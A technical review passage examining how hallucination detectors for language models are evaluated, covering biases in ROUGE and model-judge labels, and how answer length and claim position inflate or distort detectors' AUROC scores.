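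One of these judges, Qwen2.5-72B, belongs to the same family as the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the rated answers, so it may have rated them too leniently. The other, AlignScore, is a much smaller model trained to compare two texts, and it ranked the detectors in a similar order, so family bias is unlikely to explain why the length counts came last. Length did better in Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, where it was among the three best methods 31% of the time even under the average of several judges.

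### Relabelling the same answers

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much a change of labels can affect a single detector's measured performance. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets, including NQ-Open, which consists of real Google queries. The researchers labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

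For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE and 0.584 under the judge. The paper's headline figure for this drop is 45.9%, which is the difference of 0.268 divided by the lower AUROC. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is about 31%. Perplexity's lead over chance (0.5) shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

The two sets of labels gave Mistral very different accuracies on these questions, 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge. ROUGE must therefore have marked wrong at least four in five of the answers that the judge marked correct. The prompt told the models to answer "as briefly as possible", but they often did not.

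If ROUGE's errors were random, switching to better labels should have raised the AUROCs. With Mistral, AUROCs fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of detector and dataset. With Llama, they fell in 11 and rose in 7, and perplexity's average hardly changed (0.715 under ROUGE and 0.725 under the judge). The 45.9% drop is the largest among these 36 results and is not typical.

### Adding examples and repeating sentences

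The researchers also used few-shot prompting, adding five example questions with short answers, such as "Paris", to the prompt. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open. Eigenscore measures how much activations vary across several sampled answers, and effective rank measures how many dimensions an answer's activations spread over.

| Detector | ROUGE, no examples | Judge, no examples | ROUGE, five examples | Judge, five examples |
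|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.804 | 0.632 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.727 | 0.619 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.772 | 0.734 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.789 | 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.874 | 0.698 |

Effective rank scores highest under ROUGE and semantic entropy scores highest under the judge, with or without examples. The examples narrowed the gap between the scores under the two sets of labels for every detector except length-normalised entropy, probably by changing the form of the answers. With examples, Mistral's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 20.9% by ROUGE but fell from 39.0% to 35.8% by the judge, so its answers resembled the references more without being right more often. With Llama, examples almost closed the gap for perplexity, which averaged 0.783 under ROUGE and 0.784 under the judge.

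In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing any facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. It also rose on the other two datasets, to 0.948 and 0.919. The researchers do not name the detector, but the starting AUROC of 0.852 matches perplexity's.

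The way ROUGE-L is calculated may explain this result. If the reference is "Paris", an answer that repeats "Paris" five times still scores 0.33 and passes the cut-off of 0.3. "In Paris" passes when written once, but scores 0.18 and fails when written five times. With more repetition, the label increasingly depends on whether the original answer was as short as the reference. Repetition may also have changed the detector's scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

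### How well do model judges agree with people?

*The Illusion of Progress* bases its claim that the judge's labels are better than ROUGE's on 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, each rated by three people. The published rates imply that 70 of the 200 were hallucinations and that the judge and ROUGE each caught 67 of them. But of the 130 answers that people accepted, the judge wrongly rejected 24 and ROUGE wrongly rejected 100. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with people was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14.

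The researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Not all of the answers can be disagreements, although an appendix describes them that way, because both methods caught nearly all of the same 70 hallucinations. The sample is good evidence of which labeller to believe when they disagree, but a poor basis for estimating how often either is wrong across all answers. Santilli and colleagues' random sample is better for that. The accuracy figures imply that disagreements were common anyway, affecting at least 31% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers when the prompt had no examples.

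Like ROUGE, the judge rejected true answers more often than it accepted false ones, with 24 mistakes of the first kind and three of the second. If the 24 rejected answers were mostly long, the judge's labels would retain a weaker form of ROUGE's bias.

The study also counts refusals as errors, which complicates the comparison. Refusals are easy to mark as wrong, so they raise both labellers' scores, and they can also raise a detector's AUROC. When given examples, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals make up more than a quarter of the answers counted as hallucinations under the judge's labels.

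Other studies also support using model judges over simpler measures. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six groups of hallucination measures on the output of 37 models. Many of the measures failed to match human judgement, and GPT-4 evaluation did best overall. In *HALP* (2026), a study of probes on models that interpret images, GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples.

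A judge can do well overall and still be unreliable on finer distinctions. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, reports that its judge matched 94% of 138 human labels on the outcome. When both the judge and the human label classed a response as a hallucination, they matched on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. Most disagreements about the outcome involved real software packages for which the model had invented a function. The researchers re-examined the human label wherever it differed from the judge's, which may have raised the agreement somewhat.

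### When the judge and the detector share a bias

Automatic labels that agree well with people's can still make a detector look better than it is, because the effect of the remaining errors depends on which answers are mislabeled. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found that researchers rarely check either the agreement or which answers are mislabeled. Of the 67 papers they surveyed on uncertainty in text generation, 61 used automatic labels, and only 14 of those compared the labels with people's.

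Ilia and Aziz then collected human labels for four small models' answers to 300 questions and compared them with several kinds of automatic label. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the best detector under human labels was the model's own stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92. Even the automatic labels that agreed well with the human ones lowered this by 0.11 on average. Random labeling errors could account for some of the drop, since they move every detector's AUROC toward 0.5 by the same proportion and so lower the best detector's score the most.

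For the smallest model, the worst detector's AUROC rose from 0.49 under human labels to about 0.80 under the least accurate correctness functions. Random errors in the labels can't explain this rise, though chance may have contributed because each comparison used only about 100 answers. Agreement with people was only a rough guide to how closely a correctness function reproduced the human-based ranking of detectors, since functions with about equal agreement differed considerably.

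The risk is greatest when the same model judges the answers and forms part of the detector. Santilli and colleagues warned that this could inflate the detector's AUROC, although they expected the effect to be limited as long as the judge made few mistakes. Ilia and Aziz's study includes such a case, since Llama 3.1 8B both wrote answers and judged them. In a plot of the errors on 100 questions, the false answers it accepted tended to be ones to which it had given a high probability per token. A detector based on that probability gives these answers low hallucination scores, which count as correct because the judge accepted the answers.

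A judge from another company may also be biased. In the same plots, errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini appeared to hurt the detector based on whole-answer probability more than ROUGE's errors did. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also mentions sensitivity to prompt wording and biases in the judge's knowledge, and warns that a judge may perform unevenly across a test set. If a judge makes more mistakes on obscure topics and a detector gives answers on those topics high scores, topic becomes a source of mutual bias, as length was under ROUGE.

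Averaging over several judges makes a detector's score depend less on the choice of judge, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a detector's AUROC could vary with the choice of a single judge by a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is about as large as many differences between detectors. They recommend computing the AUROC separately under each judge's labels and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the variation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

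Some tasks don't need a judge. A program either passes or fails its tests, and software can check whether a text meets fixed constraints, such as a required number of words. On a set of constrained writing tasks, Ielanskyi and colleagues compared the ranking of detectors under exact checks with the rankings under approximate labels. Only labels from the largest judges, with a specially adapted prompt, gave a ranking close to the exact one. The reference in these tasks was just one of many acceptable texts, so a correct answer could differ from it completely in meaning.

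For ordinary questions, Ilia and Aziz recommend labelling a sample by hand and comparing the detectors' AUROCs under the human and automatic labels. In their tests, fairly few human labels were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. They caution that the result may not carry over to a new task, model or set of detectors.

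## How much of a detector's performance does answer length explain?

Accurate labels remove one way for length to inflate a detector's AUROC, but if wrong answers really are longer, length still raises the AUROC of a score that depends on it. The size of this increase depends on how the detector computes its score and why the wrong answers are long.

### How length enters a score

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the city it names. It may stop there or continue with highly predictable tokens, each with a probability of 0.99.

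| Tokens in the answer | Whole-answer probability | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 0.50 |

The model assigns the city the same probability in all three rows. The longest answer looks the most doubtful by whole-answer probability but the least doubtful by perplexity, because its 99 easily predicted tokens outweigh the uncertain one in the average. Dividing by length therefore reverses the dependence on length instead of removing it.

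Scoring an answer by its lowest token probability avoids this dilution, but longer true answers still tend to score lower, because they have more chances to include a rare word. If one in fifty tokens in true answers has a probability below 0.1, a detector that flags any answer containing such a token will flag 18% of true ten-token answers and 87% of true hundred-token answers.

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, propose a compromise. Their detector averages the token probabilities within each word k to get q_k, then averages each word with its neighbour and keeps the lowest result:

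score = −log [ min over k of (q_k + q_k₊₁) / 2 ]

Averaging over pairs of adjacent words makes two doubtful words in a row count for more than one isolated rare word. In one response, the false claim that France "opposed Indian" involvement in the Vietnam War put the answer at the 99.9th percentile of this score, but only at the 39.5th percentile of perplexity. This smoothing matters most in long answers, which contain more pairs. When Qiao and colleagues replaced the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which one very low value can dominate, AUROC barely changed on short-answer questions but fell from 0.59 to below 0.39 on the longer responses in RAGTruth. Even with smoothing, the minimum tends to be lower when an answer has more pairs, so at a fixed threshold this detector should still raise more false alarms on long true answers than on short ones.

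Length may also have affected the evaluation. On short-answer questions, the new score beat perplexity by an average of 0.15 to 0.18 in AUROC, depending on the labels. Those labels were based on word overlap or embedding similarity with a reference, which can penalise long answers. This could favour the new score, which tends to rise with length, while perplexity tends to fall. With human labels, Qiao and colleagues found a lead of 0.11 on RAGTruth and 0.02 on FELM, a set of open-ended responses. The tasks also differ, so biased labels are only one possible reason for the larger lead on short-answer questions.

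Answer length also affects detectors that compare several samples, if they use whole-answer probabilities. Suppose two samples give different answers and every token has a probability of 0.9. Semantic entropy is 0.69 if the samples are equally long, but 0.57 if one has five tokens and the other fifteen, because the shorter one then gets about three quarters of the weight. Length can also raise the entropy through clustering. Two long answers imply each other only if all their details agree, so extra detail tends to split the samples into more clusters.

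### What a correlation with length proves

A score can depend on length even if its formula contains no token count. *The Illusion of Progress* examined six detectors, and Eigenscore, which is computed from activations, had the highest average correlation with length. The table shows five of the six detectors and three scores based only on length. The AUROCs use a model judge's labels and are averages over three question sets, with five example answers in the prompt.

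| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.826 | 0.894 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of the graded answer | | | 0.671 | 0.693 |
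| Mean length of ten samples | | | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | | | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The researchers suggest that Eigenscore and effective rank may mainly detect length, and the correlations support part of this claim. If Eigenscore and length were correlated only because both respond to errors, their correlation of 0.89 would require each to correlate with the label at 0.89 or higher. AUROCs of about 0.7 are too low for that, so Eigenscore must track length, or something closely tied to it such as difficulty, even among answers with the same label.

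But the correlations don't show where a detector's accuracy comes from. A correlation of 0.89 leaves a fifth of the variance in Eigenscore unexplained, and that fifth could contain information about errors. Length-normalised entropy on Mistral is a clearer case, because it gave longer answers *lower* scores although they were more often wrong. If the correlation and the AUROC describe the same answers, length reduced this detector's accuracy, and its AUROC of 0.659 must come from something else.

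Perplexity correlates negatively with answer length on Mistral but positively on Llama. A negative correlation is expected if longer answers contain more easy tokens, which lower perplexity. Llama may have written a word or two when it knew the answer and a sentence when it did not, which would make its longer answers less certain. Its many refusals, which the study counts as hallucinations, could contribute to this pattern because they are usually longer than a one-word answer such as "Paris". Part of length's success at detecting hallucinations on Llama may therefore come from identifying refusals.

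On Mistral, mean length came within 0.02 of semantic entropy and beat the other detectors. On Llama, it trailed every detector in the table except effective rank. Mean length is averaged over ten samples and is the same whichever answer the judge grades, so it describes the question rather than the particular answer. It outperformed the graded answer's own length on both models, as we would expect if hard questions lead to long answers, although averaging also reduces noise. The standard deviation of the ten lengths is more like a crude sampling-based detector, since samples that vary a lot in length probably also disagree in content.

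### Dividing the same score by length

The negative logarithm of whole-answer probability equals the number of tokens times the logarithm of perplexity, so any difference in AUROC between the two scores on the same answers is due to length alone. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares the two scores in a test of 46 detectors. These are its AUROCs for Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023.

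| Test | Token count | Whole-answer probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (responses based on documents) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| PreciseWikiQA (short factual answers) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| LongWiki (long factual answers) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| NonExistentRefusal (questions about invented things) | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

On LongWiki, nearly all of this model's answers reached the token limit, so dividing by length changed almost nothing. On NonExistentRefusal, a response counts as an error if it goes along with the false premise. These errors were usually longer than refusals, so a token count reached an AUROC of 0.87. Dividing by length lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.25, meaning that perplexity was usually higher for refusals than for errors.

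On RAGTruth, whole-answer probability, which depends partly on token count, did worse than token count alone for this model. Average probability per token tended to be higher for hallucinated answers, and combining it with length made the ranking worse. For Mistral 7B on the same test, token count scored 0.70, whole-answer probability 0.76 and perplexity 0.56, so the token probabilities did add some information beyond length.

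Across the study's five length groups for RAGTruth, the share of Llama 2 13B's responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. Within groups, token count predicted hallucination only slightly better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, so most of the difference in length was between groups. Whole-answer probability still had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five Mistral groups, but it was near or below chance on Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 7B. Length therefore explains essentially all of this detector's apparent performance on Llama 2 13B, but only part of it on Mistral.

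AttentionScore takes the negative logarithm of each token's attention to itself and sums these values over the prompt and response. Because the score is a sum, it should grow with length, and its rank correlation with token count was 0.61. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.77 across the length groups on Llama 2 13B but showed no such trend on Mistral. The study found no pattern of length dependence that held across detectors and models.

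Knowing a score's formula is also not enough to predict how well it will perform. Scoring answers by their lowest token probability should make long ones look more doubtful, and long RAGTruth responses are more often hallucinated, so this score should do better than chance there. But Qiao and colleagues measured 0.34 on responses by Llama 2 13B, which is worse than chance. Some other difference between the responses, perhaps the task, must have outweighed length.

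### Length and question type in chest X-ray reports

*HalluCXR* found one of the strongest links between length and error. The researchers gave six models 856 chest X-rays and three prompts for each image, asking for a description of all findings, a yes-or-no answer about one finding, and a list of possible diagnoses. A program flagged an output if it mentioned a finding missing from the reference or left out one that the reference included. Flagged outputs averaged 1,297 characters, and the others averaged 402. Length alone predicted the flags with an AUROC of 0.782 over all outputs and 0.908 for InternVL2's outputs.

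The prompts account for most of this. InternVL2's replies to the yes-or-no question averaged 367 characters, and 34% contained a hallucination. Its replies to the other two prompts averaged 1,609 and 1,399 characters, and 97% and 99% of them contained a hallucination. At those rates, a classifier that used only whether the prompt was the yes-or-no question would have an AUROC of 0.90.

Within a single prompt, length reached 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no answers. The 0.789 partly reflects a difference between models. BiomedCLIP picks findings from a fixed list instead of writing text, so its outputs averaged 128 characters. When asked for diagnoses, it hallucinated in 79% of cases, compared with 96% to 99% for the other five models. A classifier based only on whether BiomedCLIP produced the output would reach 0.77.

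This also affects how to interpret the small gain from adding other variables to length (0.858, against 0.843 for length alone). The researchers conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk. But prompt type can largely be inferred from length, so adding it could hardly improve the prediction, whichever of the two causes the errors. A logistic regression on length alone should also have scored about 0.782 on the same data, not 0.843, because it ranks outputs in the same order as length does. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

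### More claims or less reliable claims

A long answer makes more claims, so it has more chances to contain an error. Each claim may also be more likely to be false than a claim in a short answer. Only the second effect would mean that the model is less reliable when it writes at length, but a label for the whole answer does not separate the two.

RAGTruth counts a response as hallucinated if annotators marked any part of it. If each claim is false with probability r, independently of the others, a response with n claims contains an error with probability

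1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a probability r = 0.05 of being wrong, a response with six claims has a 0.26 chance of containing an error, and one with thirty-seven claims has a 0.85 chance. For any r, raising that chance from 0.27 to 0.85 takes about six times as many claims if their reliability stays the same. If the longest Llama 2 13B responses made fewer than six times as many claims as the shortest, their claims must also have been less reliable. If errors tend to occur together, even more claims would be needed.

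The annotations offer some support for the first explanation. Of the 1,110 hallucinated responses by Llama 2 13B, 631 had fewer than 10% of their tokens marked, so the label often depends on a small error in a mostly supported text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* does not break these counts down by length, but comparing the share of marked tokens across the five length groups would test the explanation more directly. In the study of long-form answers with deterministic ground truth, the chance that an individual statement was correct fell as the answer grew longer, so the number of claims is not always the whole explanation.

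Some tests penalise short answers instead. LongWiki combines the share of an answer's claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a quota of 32. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.476, which counts as an error because it is below 0.5. Llama 2 13B averaged 19 claims per answer. Of its 1,999 answers, 1,262 would fall below 0.5 if scored only on the share of supported claims, and 1,879 would if scored only on their number. A detector that gives long answers high scores could look good on RAGTruth and bad on LongWiki if LongWiki's answers varied more in length, even if the model's claims were equally reliable on both.

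Both invented findings and omissions occur in *HalluCXR*. Long outputs have more room for inventions, while short ones leave out real findings. Of the five models whose errors a judge classified, BiomedCLIP had the fewest inventions, but more than half of its errors were omissions. Omissions in short outputs explain why the shortest fifth had a higher hallucination rate (59.1%) than the next fifth (34.6%), before the rate rose again with length.

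Low error rates on short answers can also be misleading. Only 20.9% of LLaVA-NeXT's yes-or-no answers contained a hallucination, compared with 98.8% of its diagnoses. But the correct answer was "yes" for 79% of the yes-or-no questions, and the model defaulted to "yes". When the researchers gave equal weight to questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", its accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing.

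### A warning sign or a shortcut

*HalluCXR* recommends length as a safety filter that needs neither a reference report nor access to the model. A cut-off of 745 characters caught 68.7% of the outputs with hallucinations and flagged 10.7% of those without. *The Illusion of Progress* uses the success of length to argue against needlessly complex detectors, but its limitations section acknowledges that long answers can be accurate and warns against relying too heavily on length.

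Answer length could be useful to a detector because it is easy to measure and may be a real sign of hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models write more when they elaborate on their mistakes.

However, length can stop predicting errors when conditions change. For Llama 2 13B, the token count's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.87 across four tests, and the 0.50 came from a set where almost every answer hit the token limit. The 745-character rule has the same weakness. Yes-or-no answers averaged under 400 characters for every model, so the rule would pass most of Qwen2-VL's, although 65% of them contained a hallucination. GPT-5.1's descriptions averaged 2,084 characters, so the rule would probably flag most of them, including many of the 13% that had no hallucinations. Length is no better for choosing between models. Over all prompts, GPT-5.1 wrote about 60% more than Gemini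 3 Flash, but both hallucinated in about 71% of outputs.

Both sides could be right about different uses. If a single error spoils the whole answer, as it might in a medical report that goes out without review, a long answer is riskier than a short one even when their claims are equally reliable. Answer length is much less useful to a reviewer who checks claims one at a time. If one claim in twenty is false, an answer with 37 claims contains almost two errors on average and an answer with six contains 0.3, but in both cases the reviewer has to check an average of twenty claims for each error found. To save that reviewer work, a detector would have to indicate which claims are more likely to be false.

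## Does a detector respond to where a claim falls in the text?

A detector has to score individual claims or words to show a reviewer which parts of a long answer are doubtful. Position may then affect its measured performance. A claim can come early or late in the answer, a token can begin or continue a false phrase, and researchers choose which token's activations a probe reads. Each of these can change the detector's AUROC without making it better at telling true from false.

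### Position alone as a detector

The clearest evidence comes from vision-language models, which take an image as well as text and sometimes mention objects that are not in the photograph they are describing. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six such models describe 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. The researchers scored each object's first mention with seven detectors and with a baseline that uses only the mention's token position in the caption.

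This count had an average AUROC of 0.797, or 0.805 when divided by caption length. The best of the seven detectors averaged 0.813. The table gives the AUROC of position divided by caption length, and of the best detector for each model, on COCO and on a second image collection, Objects365.

| Model | Position, COCO | Best detector, COCO | Position, Objects365 | Best detector, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
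| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.846 | 0.834 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.847 | 0.840 | 0.734 | 0.754 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.763 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.631 | 0.693 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.570 | 0.715 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.727 | 0.802 | 0.570 | 0.716 |

On COCO, position beats every detector for both LLaVA models but trails the best detector by 0.03 to 0.08 for the last three models. On Objects365, it is close to chance for Qwen3VL and Gemma-4. But position came within 0.02 of the best detector on COCO for two later models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, so model age doesn't explain the difference.

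Biased labels could account for some of position's success in predicting hallucinations. The labelling program looks for object names in the caption and checks them against a list of what the photograph contains. If a caption of an empty park includes a remark that people would enjoy a sunny afternoon there, the program counts "people" as a hallucination. Such remarks probably tend to come at the end of a caption, which would bias the labels in favor of any detector that gives late words high scores. Chen and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, remove words that did not refer to objects in the picture. This removed 10–15% of the objects for three of the models, and the detectors' relative performance stayed similar.

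### Deleting and replacing the earlier sentences

Some detectors depend on position because of how they compute their scores. As a model writes a word, it gives each part of the image and each earlier token an attention weight, and the weights sum to one. Suppose an image has 500 parts and the model spreads its attention equally over them and the caption so far. The image receives 98% of the attention after ten caption tokens but only 83% after a hundred. A detector that treats low attention to the image as a sign of hallucination would give the later word a higher score solely because of its position.

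Real attention is not equal, so Chen and colleagues tested the dependence with two interventions. In the first, they took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later, deleted all the complete sentences before the object's own, and recomputed the scores. This moves the word close to the start, but it also removes information. In the second, they kept the word roughly where it was and replaced the earlier sentences with generic ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced."

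Deletion and replacement both remove the original content, but only deletion changes the position much, so the difference between their effects estimates the effect of position. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, deletion lowered the detector's score by 1.00 and replacement lowered it by 0.07. By this estimate, position accounts for 93% of the fall.

| Detector | What raises its score | Share of the fall due to position |
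|---|---|---|
| Contextual Lens | The word's activations resemble no part of the image | about 20% |
| GLSim | The word's activations resemble neither the relevant parts of the image nor the end of the prompt | about 67% |
| SVAR | The model pays little attention to the image | about 93% |
| PAS | The model pays much attention to the caption so far | about 98% |

A fifth detector, Internal Confidence, uses only the activations for the image, so neither intervention affects it. Scores from the two detectors based on output probabilities rose instead, because deleting the earlier sentences made an object's name less predictable. Position accounted for about 46% of the rise in one of these scores, the word's negative log-probability.

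The percentages are approximate because the calculation assumes that the effects of content and position are additive, and because the generic sentences still carry some information about what a caption is like. The percentages also describe changes in score, not accuracy, so a detector's score could contain information about errors even if position accounted for 93% of this change.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS show little sign of carrying information beyond position. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on position, then added the detectors in groups. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where chance equals the share of objects that are hallucinated (0.23 for this model). Position alone reached 0.51. Adding SVAR and PAS gave 0.53, which the researchers treat as no real gain. The two detectors based on similar activations raised it to 0.61, Internal Confidence to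 0.66 and the output probabilities to 0.71. The weakest detectors by AUROC contributed as much as some stronger ones because they added information that position did not provide. For Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, however, SVAR and PAS improved substantially on position.

A test with a blank image shows a similar difference between models. Chen and colleagues kept the captions and labels but replaced each photograph with a plain gray image. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, Internal Confidence and the output probabilities fell to chance or below, while SVAR and PAS barely changed, so their performance there cannot have come from comparing the caption with the photograph. On Qwen3VL, SVAR and PAS both did worse without the photographs, so the same formula can measure different things in different models.

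### Why later objects are more often invented

*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) measured hallucination by claim position in 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5. The model hallucinated 4.12% of the objects it mentioned in the first claim, 9.74% in the third and 17.92% from the fourth onward.

One explanation is that models mention large, obvious objects first and small ones, which they get wrong more often, later. An object's visibility would then be a confounder. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking the models to begin with the smallest or least obvious things in the picture. They compared only objects that appeared under both this prompt and the ordinary one. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, hallucinations came much earlier under the new prompt, and SVAR and PAS did little better than chance. Position predicted hallucinations no better than the output probabilities did. The effect was smaller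 on Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4.

Alternatively, a model may rely more on its own earlier words as the caption grows. Having written "table" and "plate", it may add a fork that isn't there. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) altered the image or text given to models and concluded that context may be a deeper cause of late hallucinations than length. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, found that removing the image changed LLaVA-1.5's output probabilities less when its answer was hallucinated than when it was correct. Their test used single yes-or-no questions, so it supports the idea that language habits influence hallucinations, but not that this influence grows along a caption.

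The small-objects-first prompt doesn't rule this out. If errors are more common for both hard objects and objects mentioned late, putting the hard ones first makes the two effects partly cancel, so position can appear not to predict errors even when it contributes to them. Either way, users of SVAR or PAS can lose most of the detector's accuracy when the prompt changes.

### Later claims in long texts

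Errors can also become more common towards the end of a text when no image is involved. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had models write long summaries of Wikipedia articles. They divided each summary into fifths and scored how well the source supported the facts in each fifth. For articles of about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline across the eight article lengths tested.

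Yang and colleagues did not test a detector that uses only position, but we can roughly estimate its AUROC from their figures. If each score is the share of supported facts and each fifth of an article has the same number of facts, ranking facts by fifth alone gives an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57 for Llama across all article lengths, and between 0.44 and 0.52 for Mistral. Both ranges are far below the 0.85 that position reached for LLaVA's captions.

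Even Llama's modest decline may partly come from the scoring. An automatic check compared each fact with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that combines several passages could score low even if it is accurate. Human-written news summaries scored lower in the middle but recovered towards the end, which is some evidence against this explanation. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that attention explains the decline, because Llama attended more to its own text near the end of a summary while Mistral's attention changed little. A comparison of two models cannot establish the cause.

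Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about obscure subjects. They computed AUROC at each relative position in answers of up to six claims and in answers of seven to twelve, and the detectors did no worse on late claims. There were too few longer answers for a firm result, so errors might still rise in texts as long as Yang and colleagues' summaries, some of which ran to 45 sentences.

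Their way of scoring claims also protects against position effects. The detector receives each claim by itself, without the question or the rest of the answer, so its score cannot depend directly on where the claim appeared. Their own detector, INTRA, still had an AUROC of 0.735 on these claims. Position could matter only indirectly, for instance if late claims concerned more obscure facts. The method requires claims that make sense alone, and the researchers removed 21% of them for being too vague, such as "He rose to international fame."

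None of these text studies reports an AUROC for position alone or repeats the paired interventions, so the caption results are mainly a reason to check text detectors for the same problem. Position could affect detectors that sum attention to a supplied document, because SVAR sums attention to an image in the same way, but how much of their accuracy comes from position is unknown.

### Later turns in a conversation

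An answer can also come late in a long conversation. In *Robustesse des LLM dans les contextes longs, hallucinations et détection*, Jara--Mikolajczak, Lavergne and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on answers to single trivia questions, then applied them to conversations of up to 400 questions, or about 13,000 tokens. Neither the seven models' error rates nor the probes' performance changed noticeably with the turn number.

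In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same 100 questions after conversations of increasing length. The models' error rates stayed broadly stable up to 75,000 tokens, but two models with about 4 billion parameters made more errors at 100,000. The probes for the two largest models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, remained accurate at every length, while the probes for the smaller models had mixed results.

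The probes' performance varied widely between models, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.92 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.47 for Gemma 3 1B. Much of this gap reflects how often each model was right. The researchers treated correct answers as the positive class, so the chance level is the share of correct answers, which was 0.82 for the larger model and 0.24 for the smaller. They suggest a different explanation, that larger models have richer internal representations. The difference in chance level doesn't affect the comparison across turns, because each model's error rate stayed nearly constant from turn to turn.

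The result is encouraging for chatbots that answer many short questions, but it provides little evidence about late claims within one answer. The researchers shuffled the questions, so hard ones were no more likely to come late. When a model writes a caption or a biography, it determines the order of the facts, and the least certain ones may come last.

### The first token of a false phrase

Position has the opposite effect within a false phrase, where detectors that use output probabilities work better on the first token than on later ones. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth's annotations of unsupported words to compare the tokens at each position in a false phrase with tokens outside such phrases. Across four models, entropy and perplexity had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 on first tokens but only slightly above 0.5 on later ones.

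When a model gives the false answer "Johannes Vermeer painted it", it may have assigned similar probabilities to several painters, but once it has written "Johannes", "Vermeer" is easy to predict. False phrases in RAGTruth typically had six to eight tokens. If every one had seven, and a detector had an AUROC of 0.80 on the first token and 0.52 on the other six, its AUROC over all false tokens would be only 0.56. A detector can therefore have a low token-level AUROC even if it detects the start of most false phrases.

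However, entropy on the first token measures the model's uncertainty before it chooses that token, not whether the token is false. It would have been the same if the model had then written "Rembrandt". A high value marks a place where an error is likely, but it may also mark the start of many true names and dates, which are harder to predict than words such as "the". Snel and Oh compared false phrases with supported text, but grouped the supported tokens by their distance from the start of a passage. Comparing false names with true ones would show how much of the 0.8 comes from errors and how much from the kind of word.

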